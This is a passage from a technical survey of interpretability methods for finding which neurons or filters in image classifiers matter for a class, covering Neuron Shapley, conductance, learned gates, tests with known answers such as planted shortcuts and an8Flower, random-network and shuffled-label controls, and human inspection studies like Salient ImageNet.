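Dhamdhere and colleagues limited the ablation test to 100 pictures because their computation of conductance scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) removed this obstacle in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* by proving that conductance equals integrated gradients, a standard method for pixels, applied to the hidden layer. Standard software can compute it in that form. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this version to find important neurons in a language model that ranks texts for a search query.

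### Removing filters in random order

Influence and conductance explain scores. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, measure performance instead, such as the share of boat pictures that the network recognises. Let V(S) be the performance when only the filters in the set S work normally and every other filter stays at its average output. With n filters in total, the value of filter i is

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

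where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. The same value results from removing all the filters in a random order, noting how much performance drops when filter i goes, and averaging over all orders. Two interchangeable boat filters, one of which would be enough, get half the credit each.

Filters can be removed in too many orders to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou sample the orders and take two shortcuts, each of which reduces the computation roughly tenfold. They stop removing filters once the network barely works, and they keep sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain.

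Removing a random 10% or so of the filters in Inception-v3 is enough to break the network, which reduces the credit given to filters with backups. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network works perfectly until 10% of its filters are gone and not at all afterwards. A filter without a backup then gets credit whenever it is among the first 10% removed, which happens in 10% of the orders. A filter with one backup gets credit only if both are among the first 10% and the backup is removed first, which happens in about 0.5% of the orders, so its value is 20 times smaller. The formula handles backups well in a network with two filters, but in a fragile network with thousands it may still give little credit to filters that have them.

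Removing the 10 filters with the highest values for overall accuracy reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The network relies on these high-value filters for images in general, so identifying them gives little information about which features matter for boats.

To find filters for one class, Ghorbani and Zou used the network's recall on that class as V and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each class they show (carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells), removing 40 filters destroyed most of the network's ability to recognise the class but left overall accuracy intact. The exclusion helps preserve overall accuracy because losing the excluded filters would hurt most classes. It also rules out any filter that is important both for the chosen class and for many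 others. One of the filters selected for "dumbbell" responds to dumbbell shapes and another to people with bare arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells.

Ghorbani and Zou also compared their method with conductance. After they removed the top 10 filters for "carousel", the network still recognised 20% of the carousels when they ranked filters by Shapley value and 64% when they ranked them by conductance. After they removed 20 filters, the figures were 8% and 40%. The evidence is thin because they used only 25 pictures to select the filters and 25 to test them. The test also favours Shapley values, because they measure how removing filters affects recall, while conductance measures contributions to a score.

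They describe the two methods as needing about the same amount of computation. On a cluster of 100 machines, Shapley values for overall accuracy took 21 hours and conductance took 19. But they computed the conductance of each of the 17,216 filters separately, which took 46 million gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues derived a form of conductance that needs only one backward pass per step for all the filters, so 100 pictures with 50 steps each should need only 5,000 passes. Conductance then takes far less computation than Shapley values, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants lists for 1,000 classes.

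### Learning which filters to switch off

All the rankings so far score units one at a time and don't determine how many to keep. "Critical Subnetworks", as Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas call the method in their survey, instead searches for a set of filters that together are enough to recognize one class.

An early version is in Wang, Hu and Su (2019), *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*. They give each filter a gate, a number that multiplies the filter's output, and leave the network's own weights alone. For class c, they choose the gates λ to minimise

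average of BCE(σ(f_c(x)), σ(f_c(x; λ))) + γ · Σ|λ_i|.

Here f_c(x) is the full network's score for the class, f_c(x; λ) is the score with the gates in place, and σ converts a score to a number between 0 and 1. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises differences between the two converted scores. The second term applies the lasso penalty to the gates, which pushes the gates of unnecessary filters to zero.

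The gates must therefore reproduce the network's own score, including its mistakes. The labels are used only to choose the training pictures, which are all 1,000 pictures of the class and 1,000 others. Five rounds of training take about 10,000 forward and backward passes per class.

Using σ makes a score of 0 the boundary between "boat" and "not boat", which is a weakness. A network trained to pick the highest of 1,000 scores has no such boundary, because adding 5 to every score changes none of its answers. Wang and colleagues say that the networks do well at this yes-or-no task anyway and that the reduced networks perform comparably to the full one, but they give no accuracy figures for either claim.

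They tested the gates indirectly. Heatmaps drawn with the reduced network for a class located the object more accurately than those drawn with the full network in 16 of 18 combinations of network and heatmap method. In ResNet50, for example, the error of plain gradient heatmaps fell from 49.2% to 41.6%, though the error of Grad-CAM rose from 42.6% to 45.1%. Similar classes, such as breeds of dog, also tended to have similar gates. Both results suggest that the gates retain something specific to the class, but neither shows that the network needs the filters that the gates keep.

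*Interpret Neural Networks by Extracting Critical Subnetworks* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2020) defines a critical subnetwork as a group of channels whose suppression would severely reduce performance. The 2019 objective is instead meant to find filters that are *sufficient* to reproduce the score. A set of filters can be sufficient even though removing it does no harm, because other filters can act as backups.

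### Where effect and prediction part

The next table shows how the methods would treat four kinds of unit in a simple network where only the final layer follows these units. It assumes a moderate budget or penalty, and the values for influence and conductance are averages over boat pictures. The glare filter is the suppressor from the earlier example.

| Unit | Regression | Influence | Conductance | Neuron Shapley | Gates |
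| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water filter with no weight in the boat score | Often selected | No credit | No credit | No credit | Closed |
| Filter with the same response to every picture and a positive weight | Not selected | Credit | Credit | No credit | Open |
| Glare filter that cancels noise in a hull filter | Selected | Credit | None on average | Credit | Open |
| One of two identical filters | Perhaps selected | Credit | Credit | Some credit | Perhaps open |

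The water filter is the clearest case for ranking by effect, since only the regression would put it on the list.

The best argument for the regression is the filter with a constant response. This filter does not help separate boats from other pictures, and the regression correctly ignores it. Neuron Shapley also ignores it, because the method sets each removed filter to its average response. Conductance does not, but subtracting the average over all images corrects this, as in the last column of the first table.

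Attribution patching, a method used on language models, makes a similar comparison with much less computation. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the unit's responses to two inputs. With a typical boat picture and an average picture, this gives 0.4, 0 and 0 for the three units in the first table. In deeper layers, it has the same weakness as other methods that rely on a single gradient, and would assign zero to the hull filter whose score has reached its maximum.

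Effect-based methods give different results for the glare filter. Its contribution is large in any one picture with glare, but the positive and negative contributions cancel over all boat pictures, so its mean conductance is zero. Its influence is −1 for every picture, so averaging does not cancel it. Switching from regression to a ranking by effect therefore does not reliably remove suppressors.

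It is hard to say how often the two approaches disagree in real networks. The prediction test of Dhamdhere and colleagues suggests a good deal of agreement, since the filters with the most effect on the scores were also good for distinguishing the classes. Neither they nor Ghorbani and Zou included the natural comparison, a lasso limited to the same number of filters. Results from separate papers can't replace that comparison. Removing ten filters for "carousel" in Inception-v3 did more damage than removing about five regression-selected filters per class in VGG16, but the networks, layers and numbers of filters differ.

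Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas observe that most methods come with a test tailored to the way they work, which makes the methods hard to compare uniformly. Their paper *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations* (2023) proposes a common test that measures how well the heatmaps of the selected units match annotated objects, parts, colours and textures. It covers the regression method, a network with built-in prototypes and a method based on topics. However, this tests whether the heatmaps make sense to people, so a water filter could pass easily even if the network never uses it for boats.

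One can also combine the two approaches, as CUTTIE does when it tests relevance scores instead of responses. For ResNet50, a simpler combination takes almost no extra computation. The regression selects filters in the last convolutional layer, whose averaged maps feed directly into the class scores, and one then looks up each selected filter's weights for "boat" and for the rival classes. A filter that raises the boat score no more than the rival scores is probably a case like the water filter.

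## Tests in which the right answer is known

When a network is trained on photographs, nobody knows which features it should have used. Someone can outline the boat in every picture, but the network may have relied on the water to recognize it. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, warn that the pixels people consider relevant can differ from the ones a network uses, so a correct heatmap may appear wrong.

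They also scored eight kinds of heatmap on ImageNet photographs with several standard measures, which disagreed. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a picture, came third when they checked whether the hottest pixel lay on the object (89.5%). It came last when they multiplied each picture by its heatmap and measured the fall in the class score, which averaged 97.0%, compared with 14.0% for the best method. Without a known right answer, it is hard to tell which measure to believe.

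### Flowers that differ in one part

Oramas and colleagues made a set of pictures, an8Flower, in which they controlled the difference between the classes. They started from a 3D computer model of a plant. In the six-class version, the classes differ only in the colour of the flower. The twelve-class version adds six classes in which the stem has those colours instead. For each class they rendered 40 views from all sides, cut five crops from each view and rotated each crop by five angles, which gives 1,000 pictures. They released each picture with a mask that marks the region that determines its class.

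In the six-class version, nothing else in the picture distinguishes the classes, so an accurate network must use the colour of the flower. The right answer may be less clear-cut in the twelve-class version. If the flower keeps one ordinary colour in all six stem classes, the network can use that colour to narrow the answer to those six, although the mask covers only the stem.

To compare a heatmap with a mask, one keeps the heatmap pixels above a threshold and computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. Bau and colleagues use the same measure to label filters.

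| Threshold | Heatmap pixels kept | Of these, inside the mask | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 300 | 90 | 90/310 = 0.29 |
| Medium | 80 | 60 | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| High | 30 | 30 | 30/100 = 0.30 |

Oramas and colleagues report the area under the curve of IoU against threshold, roughly the average IoU over all thresholds (36% for these three). High scores are hard to get. Even a heatmap that is zero outside the mask scores only 50% if its values inside are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because each threshold removes part of the correct region.

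The next table gives Oramas and colleagues' results in per cent, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation. The reported spread is below 1 point except for the enlarged response maps, where it is 2.6 and 1.3 points. The first three rows use the filters the regression selected and differ only in how the heatmap is drawn. The other rows use existing heatmap methods without selection.

| Heatmap | 6 classes | 12 classes |
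| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected filters, enlarged response maps | 16.8 | 16.1 |
| Selected filters, guided backpropagation | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Selected filters, guided backpropagation without the grid pattern | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 | 19.7 |

The full method scores highest in both versions, leading the best existing method by 2.6 and 3.5 points. But changing how the heatmap is drawn, with the same selected filters, changes the score by 5.7 and 7.1 points, so the lead may not come from the selection. A fairer test of the selection compares heatmaps with a similar level of detail. Among coarse heatmaps, enlarged response maps from the selected filters nearly tie with plain Grad-CAM, 0.7 points behind in one version and 1.3 ahead in the other. Among detailed heatmaps, ordinary guided backpropagation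 from the selected filters leads Guided Grad-CAM by 1.4 and 2.5 points, which is weak evidence in favour of the selection.

A low score can therefore come from the selection or from the drawing. The regression may select the right filter, but a coarse map then spreads its response over half the plant. A good score for the wrong filter is a worse error because it goes unnoticed. In the six-class version, the flower is the decisive region in every class, so a filter that responds to the flower's outline in any colour would score well even though it cannot tell red from blue.

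Heatmaps from randomly chosen filters, drawn in the same way, would show how much the selection adds. Oramas and colleagues did not include them. One could also test the filters without heatmaps by rendering the same view once with a red flower and once with a blue one, and checking whether the response of a filter selected for "red" changes.

### Birds and faces with labelled parts

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas ran their common test on photographs of birds and faces in which people had marked parts such as noses, lips and hair. They trained three architectures (VGG19, DenseNet121 and ResNet50) on each collection. They then turned each method's output into heatmaps, applied a threshold and labeled each heatmap with the part it overlapped most.

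The two competing methods, the network with built-in prototypes and the topic-based one, use only the last convolutional layer, so Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas restricted the regression to that layer too. They also visualized its filters with Grad-CAM instead of guided backpropagation. The regression covered the parts best in four of the six combinations of network and dataset: DenseNet121 and ResNet50 for birds, and VGG19 and ResNet50 for faces.

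The score depends on both the number of heatmaps a method produces and their accuracy. For each part, the protocol adds up the method's overlaps (IoU) that are above a minimum, then divides by the number of heatmaps from all methods that are above it. If one of two methods has 30 such heatmaps on the beak with an average IoU of 0.4, and the other has 10 with an average of 0.6, the first scores 12/40 = 0.30 and the second 6/40 = 0.15, so the method with less accurate heatmaps scores twice as high.

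The restriction to one layer also matters more for some networks than for others. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas show examples of what the original regression selects when it can use every convolutional layer. In the bird examples, which use VGG19, all the selected filters come from the last convolutional layer anyway. In half of the face examples, two of the three filters come from the first four layers, so for faces the protocol tested a rather different selection from the one the original method makes.

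If a heatmap overlaps a labelled part, a person can probably name what it highlights, but the network may not use that part. Low overlap doesn't show that a heatmap is wrong, either. In the bird pictures, the heatmaps with the lowest overlap highlight foliage. If the network recognises a species partly by the trees its birds sit in, those heatmaps are correct but get a low score because nobody marked foliage as part of the bird.

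*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) argues for this reason that IoU cannot measure the quality of an explanation method. IoU can be used to judge a *network* if the heatmap is guaranteed to show the locations the network used, because a low IoU then means that the network relies on the background. As the title suggests, the paper does not accept that Grad-CAM provides this guarantee, so the bird and face results can't be used to tell a bad selection from a network that relies on the background.

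Some overlap also occurs by chance, since skin and hair cover much of a face. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) labels single units by what they respond to, and compares the IoU of a unit's best label with that of a random label. A similar random-label baseline would make the bird and face scores easier to interpret.

José Oramas helped design both the regression method and the protocol. Adapting each method to the protocol took many decisions, and the thresholds were the ones that gave each method its highest coverage on the same data. The result may still be right, but a repetition by people with no stake in any of the methods would be more convincing.

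### Planting a shortcut

Planting a shortcut in the training data gives a known answer on realistic pictures. Researchers add a cue, such as a text tag, to the training pictures of one class and then train a network, which usually learns to use the cue.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted spurious cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every picture of a child before puberty. Their other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

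They also checked that the network had learned the cue. They added it to pictures that the network had placed in other classes, and measured the fraction that switched to the class with the cue. This fraction is the network's spurious score, so if 900 out of 1,000 pictures switch, the score is 0.9. They counted a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. Because the score measures what the network does, the right answer is firmer here than for the bird and face pictures, where one can only guess what the network relies on.

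Adebayo and colleagues then tested pixel heatmaps, a method based on user-defined concepts, and a method that ranks training pictures by influence. Heatmaps and the concept method could detect the tag and the stripes when the tester already knew about them, but they did worse on the blur. When the tester did not know the cue and had only pictures without it, no method reliably distinguished the two kinds of network. Heatmaps also wrongly suggested that normal networks relied on a cue. In a study with 200 people, only the concept method helped, and only when the cue was visible and participants had been told what to look for.

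*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut, but its assessment is more hopeful. It suggests that some methods may detect cues the user does not know about.

The regression uses the training labels to choose units, and the training pictures contain the cue, so it can select a filter that responds to a tag even if nobody suspects there is one. A person still has to recognise what the filter responds to. The average of its top patches would probably show a tag clearly, but a blurred background would be easy to miss.

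False alarms are a more serious problem, because the regression never checks whether the network uses a filter. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show this problem in whole layers. They trained VGG16 networks to classify skin lesions, pasting the rim of a microscope lens onto between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. They then examined the network trained without the lens, using nine sets of pictures in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94.

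The lens could not have influenced what this network learned, yet the importance a linear probe assigned to it rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts tested. Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers. ICON divides the variance of a layer's responses among a list of concepts and the label, and assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor. Across the ten networks, ICON's value for the lens in the final scores rose from about 0% to 43% as the lens became more common in training.

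ICON works on layers and needs annotations for every concept, so it cannot replace the selection of units. But in its results, the early layers of the clean network encoded the lens because it was visible in the pictures, and the later layers removed that information. If the candidate pool includes early layers, a regression on those pictures could select a lens-detecting filter in a network that never learned to use lenses.

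One reason to run the regression on the network's own training pictures, despite the risk of memorisation, is that any cue that predicts the label there was available to the network during training. Pictures from another source may contain cues that were absent from the training set.

### Which units carry the cue

Most planted-shortcut tests concern pixels or layers. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) plants a patch in a growing share of the training pictures and measures how much of the strongest tenth of a heatmap falls inside the patch. It uses five test pictures for each share.

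*Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) tests individual neurons in language models. The shortcut is answering benchmark questions from memory, which a model can do if it is contaminated, meaning it has already seen them. The study ranks neurons by a shortcut score and patches the highest-ranked ones, replacing their responses. Patching 5,000 neurons, or 1.4% of those in Llama2-7B, lowered the contaminated model's accuracy to about the level of a clean model, whose own accuracy hardly changed under the same patching. Patching 20,000 lowered the accuracy of both models.

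The clean model makes this a strong design, because patching the 5,000 neurons would have hurt that model too if they were useful in general. The evidence would be stronger if the number 5,000 had been fixed in advance and if each architecture had more than one pair of models.

*The Deepfake Detective* (2025) takes a simpler approach to networks that detect faked pictures. It adds a distortion of known strength to the input and correlates each neuron's response with that strength. This shows which neurons respond to the distortion, but a neuron can respond without affecting the network's classification. The paper then averages the absolute correlations over the layer, which hides how the response is distributed among the neurons. Five neurons out of 500 with a correlation of 1, and the rest with 0, give the same average as 500 neurons with a correlation of 0.01.

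*Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) classes a neuron as a shortcut neuron if it both contributes strongly to the real-or-fake decision and is sensitive to the particular method of forgery. It then suppresses these neurons. The shortcut occurs naturally, so there is no independent list of shortcut neurons to compare the selected neurons with, as there would be if the cue had been planted.

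This kind of test would also suit the regression of Oramas and colleagues. The selection would be run on two networks, one trained on pictures in which most boats have a tag and the other on the same pictures without tags. Pasting the tag onto a picture and measuring how each filter's response changes shows, without a heatmap, which filters respond to the tag. A good selection would include some of those filters in the network trained with tags. Removing them should lower the spurious score, say from 0.9 to 0.2, while boats without tags remain recognisable. None of the studies of the regression described so far includes such a test.

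A method that succeeds with a tag could still fail with natural features. A tag looks the same in every picture, so one or two filters may be enough to detect it, whereas the evidence for a hull is probably spread over many filters.

### An untrained network and shuffled labels

Almost every study of selection, with or without a known answer, would be stronger if it also ran the same selection on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Yerxa and colleagues used a similar control. Anything that works equally well on the random network reflects the pictures and the architecture, not what the trained network learned.

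This could plausibly happen with an8Flower. A random filter in the first layer mixes red, green and blue in random proportions, so some filters will respond much more to red flowers than to blue ones. The regression could select those filters, and their heatmaps would fall on the flower. Running the test on an untrained network would show how close it comes to 22.5%. Ablation doesn't help in this control, because an untrained network's accuracy is already at about chance.

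The other control keeps the trained network and shuffles the labels among the pictures before the regression. Every filter the regression then selects is a false selection. With a fixed budget, the shuffled labels may well produce a list as long as the real one, so the length of a list is not evidence that its filters matter. Shuffling would also have been useful in the first experiment of Escorcia and colleagues, because shuffled attributes might have fitted nearly as well as the real ones. On new pictures, the AUC for shuffled attributes should drop to about 50%.

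Shuffling the labels can also provide an error rate, which the regression alone does not. One refits the regression on 99 random shuffles of the labels and records the largest absolute weight from each. One then keeps only the filters whose absolute weight under the real labels exceeds at least 95 of those 99 values. If no filter is related to the label, the probability of keeping any is at most 5%. Research on probes uses control tasks for a similar purpose.

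A water filter would easily pass this test, since it does predict boats. If someone has marked which pictures contain water, one can shuffle the boat labels separately among the pictures with water and those without. The shuffled labels are still correlated with water, so the water filter also gets a large weight in the shuffled runs and, unlike a hull filter, no longer stands out.

Recent work on language models has begun to use controls, though not these two. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes five checks for neurons selected by a sparse regression, as in *H-Neurons*. One check counts the selected neurons that have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the list, and treats a share above about 30% as a concern. Another compares the effect of changing the selected neurons with that of changing random ones from the same layers. The paper also proposes a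 harder comparison for later work, using neurons that correlate closely with the selected ones.

A further check compares the overlap between lists from repeated selections with the overlap expected between random lists. This check is easy to pass. Two random lists of 100 neurons out of 10,000 share one neuron on average, and a regression on an untrained network would probably exceed that easily, because the same neurons go with the same labels each time. Lists from an untrained network would give a stricter comparison and require no network training. A test with shuffled labels also takes little compute, since one can store the network's responses once and repeat only the regression.

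## Comparison with manual inspection

Automatic selection reduces manual inspection but doesn't replace it, because someone still has to look at the selected filters to find out what they respond to. That person saves the time of inspecting the other filters but misses anything they would have found there.

### What a person can find without a list

Suppose a network trained on scenes has a filter for faces, and faces are about equally common in every kind of scene. A regression on the scene labels will probably not select the filter for any class, but someone looking through the whole layer would notice it.

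A person can also investigate one filter in depth. If a filter seems to respond to curves, they can draw curves at different angles and see which ones it responds to. The weights show which filters in the previous layer it combines, perhaps ones that detect short edges at neighbouring angles, and which filters in the next layer use its output. A regression weight doesn't provide this information, but such work takes far longer than glancing at some pictures. In a large network, people can therefore do it for only a few filters, and they need some way to choose them.

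People may also describe a filter differently from an automatic method. In a scene network examined in *Network Dissection*, the method labelled one filter "crosswalk", while the human description was "horizontal lines". Both descriptions could fit the same street pictures, but only "horizontal lines" would suggest that the filter also responds to a window blind.

### How well people read units

Some early studies concluded from a few example pictures that filters respond to meaningful parts of objects, such as wheels and legs. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested this on a version of AlexNet adapted for object detection. They treated its filters as part detectors and used photographs annotated with 105 kinds of part from 16 object classes.

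The test conditions favored the filters. A fitted correction adjusted the position and size of each detection, a search algorithm looked for the best combination of filters for each part, and the network had already trained on the test pictures. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts had a detector with an average precision above 30%. These were mostly large parts, such as torsos, or distinctive ones, such as wheels.

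Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then used human judgement, which does not depend on a fixed list of parts. For each filter and object class, annotators looked at the ten images with the strongest responses and decided whether the highlighted regions showed the same thing. Most filters showed no consistent pattern. On average, 7% responded consistently to a part of the object, and about 10% to something else, such as a colour or a group of parts.

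About nine filters per class were largely responsible for recognising it, and 40% of these responded to a part, a higher share than among filters in general. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this overlap may be why parts had seemed so common in casual inspection. A list of selected filters should therefore be much easier to interpret than a random sample, although more than half of the important filters still didn't correspond to a part.

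A person who reads only the important filters misses most of the readable ones. In a layer of 256 filters, about 18 (7%) are readable, and only about four of those (40% of nine) are among the nine important filters. The other 14 may be interesting, but they apparently contribute little to recognising the class.

People did much better in the evaluation of *Network Dissection*. Raters looked at 15 pictures for each filter of an AlexNet trained on scenes and decided whether a human-written description fitted most of the highlighted patches. They agreed with the description for 194 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer (76%) and 57 of the 96 in the first (59%).

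The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the raters and annotators saw different pictures. The raters saw the pictures that activate a filter most across all classes, while the annotators saw the ten that activate it most within each class. A wheel filter is easy to recognise from its top pictures overall, but its top ten pictures of sheep probably have nothing in common. For a question about one class, the pictures from that class are more relevant.

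A stricter test of understanding is to predict how a filter will respond to a new picture. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten participants saw reference pictures for a filter and then chose which of two new photographs would also produce a strong response. They were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% when the references were synthetic images generated to activate the filter strongly. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

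So ordinary photographs are better for interpreting a selected filter. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas also warn that images synthesised from a network's internal representations can be noisy and invite confirmation bias. In a second experiment with 23 participants, Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group that small.

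The 92% accuracy is close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. People chose between two photographs, one from those that activated the filter most strongly and one from those that activated it most weakly. Someone who mistakes an "animal" filter for a "pet" filter will still choose correctly between a dog and a lorry. The photographs with the strongest responses also may not show other things that activate the filter to, say, 70% of its maximum.

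Accuracy fell to 73% with only one photograph as a reference. Oramas and colleagues present each selected filter as a single average of 100 patches, which may have a similar drawback, since an average blurs the differences between the patches. Showing some of the individual patches next to the average would take almost no extra work. Oramas and colleagues also recommend adding simple user studies to make sure the pictures mean something to their intended users.

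People's judgement may also be unreliable when a picture comes with an answer attached. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues) tested four kinds of explanation for single predictions with nearly 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the explanations for *wrong* predictions convincing. When participants compared explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they were right about 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The study did not test explanations of filters, but the same bias could easily affect someone who knows that a filter is on the list for "boat" and looks for something nautical in its pictures. Hiding the class name until the reader has described the filter would reduce the problem.

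### How much looking a list saves

In the tests by Meynen and colleagues, the regression selected an average of 5.4 of the 512 filters in VGG16's last convolutional layer for each class. At one minute per filter, inspecting the selected filters for one class takes about five minutes, compared with eight and a half hours for all 512.

The saving shrinks as the number of classes grows, because the lists together cover more of the layer. The table shows how quickly it would shrink if each class's list were drawn at random from the 512 filters.

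| Classes | Filter and class pairs | Different filters to read | Share of the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1% |
| 10 | 54 | 52 | 10% |
| 100 | 540 | 335 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 5,400 | 512 | 100% |

Similar classes share filters, so real lists overlap more than random ones, and the true numbers in the third column should be lower. Still, with 5,400 pairs, the average filter is on more than ten lists. Someone who wants to understand all 1,000 classes may as well inspect every filter in the layer. Selection is most useful to someone with a question about a few classes.

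This calculation assumes that a person needs to read each filter only once. One reading is enough to say what the filter responds to, but not to decide whether the network is right to use it for a given class.

### Five units per class, judged by a crowd

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) combined automatic selection with human judgement to find spurious features. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it, like fingers in pictures of sticking plasters.

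They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial alterations, because units in such networks often respond to things people can recognise. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 units. For each class, they selected the five units with the largest mean contribution to the class score over the training images that the network assigned to the class.

Crowd workers then saw two panels. One described the class with names, a definition, links and three photographs. The other showed the five pictures of the predicted class that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions altered to increase its response. The altered versions help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered version showed that the unit responded to the wires.

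Five workers judged whether each unit responded to the main object, to a separate object or to the background, and the majority decided. They classed 160 of 1,160 units as spurious, counting a unit once for each class. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious unit, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" all five units were spurious. Singla and Feizi had picked classes on which several networks were especially accurate or inaccurate, so these proportions may not hold for ImageNet in general.

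Singla and Feizi also checked whether the judgements, based on only five pictures, extended to more. For each spurious unit, they took the 65 pictures of the class that activated it most strongly and had workers compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers said the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both groups.

The workers judged only what a unit responds to, so their verdicts don't show whether a network depends on it. Singla and Feizi tested this separately by adding noise to the highlighted regions and measuring the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. For "drake", a male duck, the network recognised 95.4% of the pictures without noise. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes with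 a spurious unit, corrupting some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than corrupting some core feature.

This is a strong result for the method because a person who had looked at five units could point to something that a different network relied on. However, it concerns visual features and doesn't show which units of the ordinary network represent them.

The selection step also has weaknesses. A unit can have a large mean contribution even if it raises the class score equally on every picture, as in the earlier example. The workers found more spurious units among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough search may need more than five units per class. They also note that the method may miss features that have no location in the picture, such as a person's gender.

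*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes. Of the 5,000 combinations of class and unit, workers judged 4,370 core and 630 spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious unit. The check on further pictures covered the 260 that activated the unit most strongly for each combination. It succeeded for 96.5% of the core units but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so extending a verdict to many pictures is somewhat less safe for spurious units.

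One unit, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for "Alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski" but core for "valley" and "volcano". A person can learn what the unit responds to by inspecting it once, but has to judge its relation to each class separately. For these judgments, automatic selection saves just as much work with 1,000 classes as with one.

Automatic selection also saves money. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 workers judged the selected units for the 768 added classes, completing about 140 tasks each at $0.10 per task. The total was $1,920, or about 240 hours of work at the reported average pay of $8 an hour. Having five workers judge all 2,048 units for each of these classes would have cost about $786,000.

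### Directions instead of single units

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) also showed a person a short list for each class, but the list contained directions, which are weighted combinations of units. They looked for features that appear in only some pictures of a class, which a ranking by mean contribution can easily miss. Suppose a hummingbird feeder adds 4 to the score for "hummingbird" in the 15% of pictures where it is clearly visible and 0 in the rest, while plumage adds 1 in every picture. The feeder's mean contribution is 0.6, so it ranks below plumage by mean contribution, but it ranks first by how much the contribution varies between pictures.

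To find such variation, Neuhaus and colleagues list the contribution of every last-layer unit to the class score, for every training picture of the class. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these lists vary most. Direction v contributes

α(x) = (sum of the entries of v) · ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, v⟩

to the score of picture x, where ψ(x) is the list of contributions, ψ̄ is its average over the class, and the angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Suppose there are two units, and a picture exceeds the class average by 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The direction (0.8, 0.6) contributes 1.4 × 1.1 = 1.54 and the direction (−0.6, 0.8) contributes 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04. Together they give 1.5, which is exactly how far the picture's score lies above the class average.

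For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, the method starts from a grey image and alters it to increase α. It keeps the ten directions whose altered images the network most confidently assigns to the class. A machine-learning researcher looked at the altered image, five training pictures and heatmaps for each of these directions. The researcher marked a direction as spurious if the altered image mainly showed something other than the object, the training pictures all contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object.

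This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 marked directions and kept 322. The crowd workers in the Salient ImageNet studies needed about 19 minutes of paid work per class at the rates above, but five independent judgements are harder to bias than one.

| Study | Classes | Inspected per class | Judged spurious | Classes affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
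| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 5 units | 160 | 93 |
| Singla and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 units | 630 | 357 |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 directions | 322 | 233 |

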